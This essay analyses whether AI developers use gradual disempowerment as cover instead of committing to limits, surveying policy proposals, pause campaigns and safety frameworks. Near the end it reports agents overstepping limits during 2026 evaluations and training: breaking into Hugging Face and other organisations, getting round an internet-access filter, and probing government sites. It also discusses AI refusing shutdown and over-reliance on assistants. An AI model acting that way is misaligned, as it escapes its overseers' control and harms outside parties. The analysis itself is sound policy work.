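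*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the argument in more detail. It adds a premise that Altman leaves implicit, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time now to have more later. It also lists regulation among the possible causes of an overhang, because a moratorium on large training runs would let unused capacity build up. The argument therefore counts against one of the hard constraints that people who fear takeover might ask for. Its authors found the case stronger than they had expected, but they note that both premises could be true and the conclusion still false if another path offered larger safety gains.

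The argument is convenient for OpenAI because it recommends building AGI soon, which the company was already trying to do. It would be less convenient if OpenAI applied it consistently, since anything that speeds up the supply of chips adds to the overhang. A commenter in the forum thread wrote that they would not be surprised if the argument were "a post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman already wanted, but then took it at face value. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the statement to an oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to handle climate change superbly later. The essay asks whether such a company is lying, or whether its profits would lead even honest managers to wait for a final proof that never comes.

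Altman had sent a draft to at least one critic, who reported that Altman cut and rephrased sentences to make room for other views but did not change his mind on the important disagreements. The critic thought the wording of the comments might be partly to blame. A company looking only for cover would have little need to show its draft to a critic, although asking for criticism is also an easy way to look open.

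Altman may instead have found the argument convincing, and other parts of the statement support this reading. He calls the risks existential and says that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do grievous harm. He wants independent audits before new systems are released, public standards for when to stop a training run, and cooperation between developers to slow down at critical points. He suggests that the most advanced projects may at some point need to limit how fast they increase their training compute. None of these proposals had a date or triggering condition, so the statement committed OpenAI to very little. But Altman discussed takeover openly, so he is an odd precedent for people who use a milder risk to avoid the subject. He also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly, which leaves less time to adapt than "slow takeoff" suggests.

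OpenAI's use of the overhang argument is the closest of Ngo's examples to cover. The company acknowledged the danger and used an idea from the safety debate to argue for going ahead, without giving anything up. Readers can't tell from the text whether OpenAI would have slowed down if the argument had favored doing so.

### What Ngo's examples can show

Ngo chose these three examples because they look like misuse, and he presents all of them as things that happened to Christiano's views, so they are closer to one long case than to three independent ones. They can show that an idea can lose its most alarming part as it spreads, and that a chief executive can fit a safety argument into a plan his company already has. Ngo doesn't count the ideas that spread without being misused, so the examples can't show how often this happens.

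He also claims that gradual disempowerment is *particularly* prone to misuse. Supporting that claim requires comparing it with other ideas, including takeover. People can also use fear of a sudden takeover to justify racing. In the same statement, Altman warns that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, which gives a developer in a democracy a reason to get there first. A fairer test would start with a list of well-known writings on AI risk, chosen without regard to how companies used them, and then record which ones companies cited and for what purpose. If companies cited writings on sudden takeover as often as milder ones when arguing for going ahead, then an idea's mildness would not be what makes it useful as cover.

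These ideas also resemble gradual disempowerment only in part. *Concrete Problems* gave company researchers a list of tasks they could do at work, and gradual disempowerment mostly doesn't. Altman's argument included a step from a shared worry to a faster schedule, and anyone who wanted to use gradual disempowerment the same way would need a similar step. Kulveit and colleagues may have supplied one when they observed that a country that holds back from AI for its citizens' sake will fall behind. They meant this as part of the danger, but an executive could quote it as a reason not to slow down.

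## What each side asks developers and governments to do

In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and researching how to align a whole society with human interests. They do not ask anyone to stop training AI models. They think a good response needs progress on all four proposals, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Judged by that list alone, the claim that a developer can endorse the concern without committing to any hard constraint looks mostly right. But two of the six authors have since spoken publicly about stopping or delaying AI development.

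### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

Measurement would be fairly cheap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount those systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also count how much popular content people still create, and treat the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can follow them. Statistical agencies, universities and grant-makers would probably pay for most of this. Developers would have a smaller part. Kulveit and colleagues want closer monitoring of how deployed models influence their users, and tests of whether frontier models can sway people's emotions, write persuasively or create new ideologies. These tests would not require a developer to delay releasing a model, even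 if the results were alarming.

Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' diagnosis, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he asks what anyone would do once the measurements revealed a problem. Kulveit and colleagues leave this question open. They say researchers still have to find the thresholds beyond which people critically lose influence, and until someone does, legislators have no number to put in a rule.

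Measuring disempowerment is also harder than it sounds. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Kulveit, their co-author Deger Turan and others were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud had suggested watching for a steep fall in sexually transmitted disease, which might mean that people had become too isolated to meet, but might also mean that public health had improved. He expects people to manipulate the more obvious measures once money depends on them. If officials tracked whether humans still received a tenth of national income, for instance, human-machine hybrids would claim to count as human.

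The proposals for limiting AI's influence come closest to a hard constraint. Regulators would require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's autonomy in particular fields, its ownership of assets, and its participation in markets. Governments would tax AI revenue progressively, redistribute the money, and use some of it to keep people involved in key sectors. Kulveit and colleagues also want social norms against AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough, though these would only constrain people who care about them.

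The regulations and taxes would cost developers money. Suppose a country turns the rule that Tarn could have set itself into law, so that no AI system may decide benefit claims unless a human official can overrule it. The ministry has to keep paying officials, applicants may wait longer, and developers sell less software there. But the rule is a hard constraint only on that one market. A developer can still train any model it likes, including the kind that worries people who fear takeover, and release it for every other use. A tax would make a stronger model less profitable without stopping anyone from building it.

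Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit gives up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A few countries acting alone would fall behind the rest, so the limits depend on international coordination. Mowshowitz describes several ways around them. An AI system could get a willing person to act as its front. People working under an AI's direction could pass off its income as their own. Human overseers may know that they can't judge a decision, and that they will lose their jobs if they argue with the machine or slow it down.

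He also argues that if countries cannot coordinate to pause AI development, they are even less likely to coordinate to stop its deployment, because nations, firms and individuals would all be competing to use it. Preventing anyone from building the systems, he says, would take far less restrictive rules than stopping their use. This undermines the charge of comfortable cover, because anyone who accepts the argument has a reason, drawn from the slow scenario itself, to prefer a pause to everything on Kulveit and colleagues' list.

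### Strengthening people and aligning societies

Governments would bear most of the cost of strengthening human influence. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests quickly enough to keep up with other machines. Developers might profit by supplying the delegates, but another proposal could reduce their sales. It asks that AI systems or their outputs be understandable enough for people to find their own way in law, science and public institutions. If a law set a standard for this, developers could not sell models that failed it for use in those areas. Kulveit and colleagues do not propose a standard, and Mowshowitz expects that meeting one would become increasingly expensive and that AI systems would find ways around it.

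The remaining proposal is for fundamental research into what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment". Technical alignment usually concerns one system, whereas this research would study how people can keep their values and their power to act within a civilisation of many interacting humans and machines. It might draw on systems ecology and institutional economics. Kulveit and colleagues think the other measures depend on this research because nobody has a convincing picture of the society those measures are meant to produce. Funders would pay for the research and it would not bind anyone, so sponsoring it would suit a developer looking for cover very well.

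### What the authors have said about a pause

David Krueger, one of the six authors and a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, wants governments to end the race to build superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people in every area. He founded the non-profit Evitable, which uses its fundraising page, Manifund's *Evitable*, to argue for an indefinite pause. It suggests an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and says this would not require mass surveillance or central control over AI. Evitable also argues that most current safety work probably won't be enough if alignment is hard, or if the catastrophe has another cause such as gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is part of the case for a pause here because, if people could lose control even when AI systems do as they are told, a developer can't promise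 that alignment research will make it safe to continue.

Krueger asked a Canadian parliamentary committee for immediate international action to slow or pause AI, and wanted every country to make this its first foreign policy priority. He said that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI, and that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even if the companies did not quickly lose control, he expected AI to replace people throughout society, with near-total unemployment and political power passing to systems that decide too fast for people to take part. He admitted that removing the chips would be costly and that there might be cheaper ways.

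In his post *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger compares the plan to controls on nuclear weapons, which slowed their spread without ending it. He thinks there could be more political will this time because superintelligence does not exist yet. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* quotes him calling for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities". In January 2026, a research project on resilience asked him how societies should prepare for AI, and he put preventing extinction first in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026).

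Krueger's demands would end frontier training, so someone can clearly worry about gradual disempowerment and still support a strict, binding limit on AI development. But that worry was not what made him a campaigner. He told the committee that he was already worried about extinction when he went to Montreal to study AI, years before the paper, and replacement by AI comes second in his testimony.

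Duvenaud is more hesitant. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors had recently agreed to say regularly that a coordinated delay in building much more powerful, superhuman systems would be good, which suggests they had noticed how little they had said about it. He thinks people rarely discuss a delay because it destroys wealth and isn't much fun, and because those who aren't building AI are left out of the fashionable group. He also doubts that a delay is feasible. He thinks the realistic version would merge most private projects into government programmes, and he fears government control because a state project that fell into the wrong hands would be harder to recover from than a private one. On balance he rated the idea as barely positive, and offered to support it if enough others did, as in a crowdfunding campaign, so his pledge commits him to nothing until they join. He didn't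 say how strongly each of his co-authors supported a delay.

Duvenaud also gave an answer that a developer could use as cover. When Wiblin asked whether AI companies could address gradual disempowerment, he said it was basically beyond their scope, although they could monitor it and help others understand it. He praised Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the work people use its models for, and wanted more companies to publish similar data. He had noticed that companies' safety commitments cover sudden catastrophes, and that nobody knows how they would cover slower harms, such as large numbers of people choosing AI partners. A single company may be unable to deal with that, but it could still support a law that also binds all its competitors, and Duvenaud's answer does not excuse it from doing so.

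### Whether the slow scenario takes progress for granted

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raised a different objection in August 2026. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress and for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without much opposition. A supporter of the charge might conclude that the slow scenario leads people to treat AI development as unstoppable.

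Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that would worsen disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as public resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and other rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike to demand protection from AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who depend on AI for their living, opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. Resistance could come before the technology if enough people believe that superhuman AI is close and act to prevent it. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

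Jedlička is criticising a forecast, and his criticism has little bearing on what Kulveit and colleagues want done. People who warn of a danger usually describe what will happen if nobody acts, and Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that they believe intervention is still possible. Jedlička's description does fit their proposals, which take the arrival of more capable AI as given and deal with its effects. To that extent he supports the claim that the paper does not include a call for a pause. But Krueger named his organisation Evitable because he thinks AI development can be stopped. Jedlička also finds similar weaknesses in many conventional accounts of AI risk, so he has not identified anything that makes gradual disempowerment especially convenient. If he is right that people will resist, fear of being replaced could lead to hard constraints.

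### What people who fear takeover ask for

The requests of people who fear takeover vary at least as much. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is among the most demanding. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The statement goes beyond takeover, since its preamble also lists human economic obsolescence and disempowerment as concerns.

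*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what such a ban might look like between states. It proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping access to current, safe applications. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, asks for a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can postpone it to 2040, so that the world is ready.

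A guest interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox describes a "Plan A" in which an American president makes a deal with China in 2028 or 2029 to slow AI development. The guest also recommends smaller steps, including tracking advanced chips and protecting whistleblowers. Another step would require developers to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. This would limit training without ending it, and an auditor could check compliance without judging whether any model was dangerous. The guest would regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow with it.

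Evaluations and technical alignment research require much less of developers. Kulveit and colleagues note that scenarios of misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including methods for keeping AI systems honest and tests for dangerous capabilities. A test constrains a developer only if someone has decided beforehand what happens after a bad result. Alignment research constrains a developer no more than ecosystem alignment does. Duvenaud worked at Anthropic on preventing a sudden loss of control while the company kept building models. A developer can therefore endorse concerns about takeover, employ testing and alignment teams, and accept no limit on its next training run.

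A person can want both research and a slowdown. Reed interviewed someone at an organisation called Resolution, which plans to work on the theory of alignment because experiments on today's models can only test systems less capable than superintelligence. The interviewee also thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially.

### What settles the policy

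People who fear the same threat can still disagree about whether anyone can solve the problem while development continues. Krueger thinks no one can, and he told the committee not to expect any amount of investment to produce reliable control or adequate safety tests in the foreseeable future. A researcher who fears takeover just as much, but expects to learn how to control strong models by experimenting on them, has a reason to keep building them. People who worry about gradual disempowerment can disagree in the same way. Someone who thinks parliaments, courts and tax systems will adapt as problems appear may be content with monitoring and taxes, while someone who thinks these institutions need decades has a reason to stop development until they are repaired. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no plausible plan exists, which seems to favour stopping, although their paper does not say so.

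People also disagree about whether a pause could work. Krueger argues that it could, because very few companies can make advanced chips and governments would have only a few places to inspect. Duvenaud points out that the leaders of the main AI companies have already failed to cooperate on this risk, and that several of them started rival companies because they feared it. He says a dramatic accident might not help, because people could agree that something had gone wrong but blame opposite causes, as they did after the Covid-19 pandemic. Reed's interviewee is less worried about the downsides of a pause, since society could spend years learning to use the models it already has.

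People also differ over whom they would trust to control AI during a pause. Duvenaud is drawn to openly released models, which anyone can download and run, because he expects AI to serve its users only when they physically own it. Open release would make a pause harder to enforce, since a government cannot easily recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Duvenaud also worries about bioweapons, and hopes for a technical fix that would let everyone have such models without enabling terrorism or power grabs. Someone who feared takeover and trusted governments more would probably restrict access to the models.

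The missing stopping condition for gradual disempowerment may be easier to supply than it seems. The Statement on Superintelligence has two conditions. The first, scientific consensus on safety and control, addresses the fear of takeover. The second, strong public buy-in, suits the slow scenario at least as well, because people could refuse on the grounds that they would lose their work or their say in how they are governed. A developer that worries only about gradual disempowerment could accept the second condition, and would then have to hold back a model that passed every safety test if the public did not want it.

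## What frontier developers say and what they have bound themselves to

At a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital on 22 July 2025, an audience member asked Altman what kept him awake at night and how people could prevent it. He described three "scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

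In Altman's first scenario, an adversary of the United States gets superintelligence before anyone else has an AI system strong enough to defend against it, and uses it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or steal everyone's money. Altman said OpenAI kept warning people about what its models could do in biology and cybersecurity. He thought the world was not taking the warnings seriously and did not know what else the company could do. The second scenario is loss of control, in which an AI system refuses to let people switch it off. Altman worried less about this than about misuse, but said it would be very grave if it happened, and that OpenAI and other companies did a lot of work on model alignment to prevent it.

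In the third scenario, models "accidentally take over the world". Nobody acts out of malice, but AI systems become so much smarter than people, and so embedded in society, that people rely on them without understanding them. Altman said some young people had already told ChatGPT everything about their lives and would do whatever it advised, and that OpenAI was studying how to respond. Later, a president might find that he could do no better than follow the advice of "ChatGPT-7", or Altman might hand OpenAI over to it. Each handover could be the right decision, yet society would have passed much of its decision-making to a system that nobody fully understood. Altman did not mention any work to prevent this.

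His third category is close to gradual disempowerment, although he starts from decisions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues start from work. He raised it with an audience of bankers straight after loss of control, so the slow scenario had not replaced takeover among the risks he was willing to discuss with them. But he could point to a whole field of research on loss of control, only one study of over-reliance on ChatGPT, and nothing on the scenario of a president who cannot govern without it.

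Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that Altman had reassured his audience about the first two scenarios but offered no comfort about the third, which seemed to trouble Altman most. This is only partly right. Altman was hardly reassuring about misuse, since he complained that nobody was listening, and he never ranked the third scenario above the others. Kendal also points out, more convincingly, that within weeks of the speech OpenAI announced it would offer its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 for a year, which would make the government more dependent on the kind of system Altman had just described.

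Altman had also told the bankers that OpenAI expected banks to adopt its products late, but some became its biggest early customers. Someone had explained to him that a bank without AI could not compete with a new one that used it for everything, and might cease to exist. Altman presented this as good news about adoption, but the same competitive pressure leads the head of Hammer Co. to fire the workers. OpenAI cannot remove that pressure alone, but it sets the terms on which it sells to governments. It could, for example, require an agency to show that its staff can still do a task without ChatGPT before handing the task over. Altman did not propose such a rule at the conference.

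### OpenAI's plan for the economy

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on preparing for superintelligence. Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that it covered topics from the tax system to the length of the working day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) highlighted its proposals for a public wealth fund, social programmes that respond quickly, and faster development of the electricity grid. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a commentary in Hybrid Horizons, also lists taxes on capital, portable benefits and trials of a shorter working week.

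OpenAI's list of risks, which Cyber Daily quotes, includes "misaligned systems evading human control" alongside lost jobs, misuse, governments that use AI to undermine democratic values, and the concentration of power and wealth. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the company mentions "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems". A company trying to replace talk of takeover with a milder worry would have had little reason to include either line.

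The remedies give the critics more support. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's argument that avoiding a concentration of wealth and control requires people everywhere to be able to use AI in ways that give them real influence. OpenAI adds that broad participation should depend on access to useful, affordable AI, not necessarily to the most powerful models. This would give OpenAI more customers. It also doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI agent may have an excellent assistant on her phone, but her old employer still doesn't need her, and the state still gets its tax revenue from other sources.

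Some of the proposals in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) would burden developers. Taxes on capital would probably fall on AI companies, and the safety section includes incident reporting, audits and plans for containing dangerous models, according to the Hybrid Horizons commentator. But all of this depends on legislators, and OpenAI describes the ideas on its web page introducing the paper as early and exploratory, a starting point for discussion. By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing which outside researchers to fund.

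According to Goldman, critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Their charge is nearly Ngo's, but it concerns an actual document, the alleged cover is a broad programme of economic reform, and takeover appears in the document. Crews, who writes for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, attacks from the opposite direction and regards schemes to control AI as tools to control society. Even a company that only wants a conversation about the economy therefore attracts opponents, though neither set of critics can make it stop training a model.

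### A lecture from inside OpenAI

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has described the slow scenario more fully than Altman did. He did so in a lecture at Harvard in autumn 2026, speaking for himself and not the company, and published the lecture as "The Silent Consensus" in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

Ball's example resembles Hammer Co., except that the managers and owners also step back, because by then people only slow the company down. Once this happens across the economy, the market may serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball thinks this could happen even if researchers make extraordinary progress on alignment.

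Ball uses the term "silent consensus" for the belief that people will inevitably give up their primacy in world affairs, or at least that it's very hard to imagine them keeping it in a future with superintelligent machines. He says people usually whisper this or only imply it. Some of them think the result would be good and others are resigned to it, but Ball detests it. He doesn't think human standing depends on being cleverer than machines, because people built civilisation and inherited it, and a citizen keeps his rights even when his neighbour has better judgement.

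Ball, like Kulveit in his remarks about researchers who flinch, describes people who half accept the scenario and avoid discussing it. His account fits Ngo's forecast less well. Ngo expects the idea to appeal to people uncomfortable with the thought of very powerful AI, but Ball expects "vastly superhuman machine intelligence" and considers it complacent to dismiss AI as a mere tool. Altman had told the bankers that he was "very much in the tool camp", although he was answering a narrower question about whether AI would develop a morality of its own. Ball speaks only for himself in the lecture, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but it shows that someone can work there and say in public that alignment would not be enough.

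### Anthropic's count of disempowering conversations

Anthropic has gone furthest in measurement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations held with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, had also co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors have this potential with their patients because they control prescriptions and explain the illness, and whether they do harm depends on how they behave.

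A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For example, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counts as mild distortion of someone's beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's. With only four levels this is a fairly loose test, since a rating of "moderate" passes even if the human chose "severe".

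Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, against less than 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. Signs of distorted action, such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote for them, appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers say this is likely to be a lower bound, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot. They also point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

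Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. A preference model, which scores answers while an assistant is in training, also sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer, although it had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not tell why. These results suggest that pleasing customers can conflict with protecting their independence. A company that wanted only cover would have had little reason to publish them.

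The study covers only part of gradual disempowerment, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario in the 2025 paper is more permanent and more structural than anything they measured. Suppose a ministry replaces all its caseworkers with an AI system. Every citizen might keep accurate beliefs and act on their own values, so the study's method would not detect any disempowerment, though citizens would have lost the officials who could once refuse an order. The researchers do suggest a possible connection. They expect that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems working alone. If such teams won because they were more efficient, but their work reflected people's values less faithfully, the economy and culture could drift away from those values.

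Anthropic attached no consequence to the numbers, and the researchers wrote that they did not want to discourage anyone from using or developing AI assistants. Nobody has a threshold for the wider loss of influence, but the method could support one for this narrower harm. Anthropic could promise, for example, not to release a model more widely if a trial showed twice as many severely distorting conversations as its predecessor had. The researchers have published their rating instructions, so an auditor with access to the conversations could repeat the count.

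### Which risks have a threshold

In 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, sorting risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks, which include slow-moving dangers, arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues left these risks out of their plan, arguing that each needs its own approach and that a developer can do little where society needs new norms or institutions. Duvenaud said much the same about AI companies and gradual disempowerment. The reasoning is sensible, but it leaves the problem to others.

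The companies' safety frameworks reflect a similar division. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangers it tests for, what result would be too dangerous, and what it would then do. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

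OpenAI also said that a danger is eligible for this list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual disempowerment is not immediate, and nobody can yet measure it with a test on a single model. It might well be impossible to remedy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but a developer would struggle to show this before a release. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of the framework, in 2023, but the 2025 revision removed it and left it to usage policies and the company's rules for how its models should behave.

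Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, next to those for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to a threshold for a social risk. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. It does not cover a person who stops making decisions because a benign assistant is usually right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that can do AI research. None of the three companies' policies sets a level of dependence on AI, lost work or concentrated power at which the company would hold back a model.

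The second of the four claims, that endorsing gradual disempowerment commits a developer to no hard constraint, therefore holds for all three companies. This matters less than it might, because concern about takeover binds them only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

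Two of their findings concern takeover directly. Companies' measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped and mostly described open research questions. When companies discussed drastic steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and didn't make clear who had the final decision. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. Vague wording has a practical value for companies because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate.

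About two months after Stelling and colleagues published their scores, Anthropic, which had scored highest, weakened its most important promise. It had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped the pledge and said it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The new condition excuses Anthropic when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to take risks is probably greatest. Anthropic made this change even though it was talking openly about the risk of a fast AI takeover.

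### The pauses of 2026

Despite the weak wording of their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

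A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to a series of summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

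Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. A month later it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In each case the developer stopped because an AI system had gone beyond its limits or might do so, not because people were becoming too dependent on AI, losing their jobs or losing influence over decisions. When an agent misbehaves, there is a logged and dated event, often with a victim who complains, whereas the slow scenario produces no comparable event. In this respect the critics are right that the fast scenario puts more pressure on a developer.

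The same events make it hard to argue that developers avoid the subject of takeover. In early September Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to independent evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

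Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had set out the company's position three days earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what a model can do. He wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever stronger successors, until it can do so safely. He wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, even if that meant giving up capability. He said that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard, as it had done before and as its framework required.

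Lehane's wording is milder than Krueger's or Yudkowsky's. He writes about monitoring, human control and misalignment, which he defines as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent. He doesn't say that an AI system might seize power. A critic could argue that OpenAI now presents takeover as a fault that engineers can watch for and repair, so it no longer needs a gentler scenario as cover. But misalignment of this kind is the first step in most takeover stories, and a reporter could still ask Lehane why OpenAI was training the models he had just described.

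He says much less about the slow scenario. He mentions concentration of power once, arguing that public rules would reduce it because the leading laboratories now largely write their own. He does endorse California's SB 1119, which addresses one diffuse social harm by requiring age checks, independent audits, parental controls and other safeguards for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use. If it became law, OpenAI would have to change a product but could go on training and releasing new models as before.

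Lehane calls for a standard but names no test result at which every developer should stop, and Amodei's second step does not include one either. The companies decided on most of the pauses after something had gone wrong, and they chose for themselves when to resume. In September, though, OpenAI applied a condition it had stated in advance in its Preparedness Framework. On the 1st, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The threshold limited the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on the 3rd and restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

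### What the largest companies leave out

Most companies that build or use AI say far less than OpenAI and Anthropic do. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They checked 539 documents against a list of 24 AI risks, using a language model to sort the passages and people to review every result. They compared the findings with an earlier survey in which 272 experts judged how severe the harm from each risk could be by 2030.

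None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk that power could become concentrated in the hands of those who control advanced AI, or the risk that a race between developers could make AI less safe, although experts had placed both among the five most severe risks. The companies most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%). About a third acknowledged no AI risk.

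The item on the list that most resembles gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and losing the ability to shape their lives. Four of the 100 companies acknowledged it, and two acknowledged misalignment. If gradual disempowerment were a comfortable way to appear concerned, many more companies would probably have cited it. They chose discrimination and fraud instead, perhaps because laws already forbid both and companies already have departments that deal with them.

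These results apply only partly to frontier developers. Saeri and colleagues chose companies by their stock market value, so the sample includes Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which are not listed. Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, and they acknowledged about eight risks each, against an average of three for all 100. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination, and only two acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI would have done better on this measure, since its policy paper names both misaligned systems and concentrated power. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February, before the incidents of the summer. They also note that whether a company mentions a risk in public does not show whether it is managing that risk.

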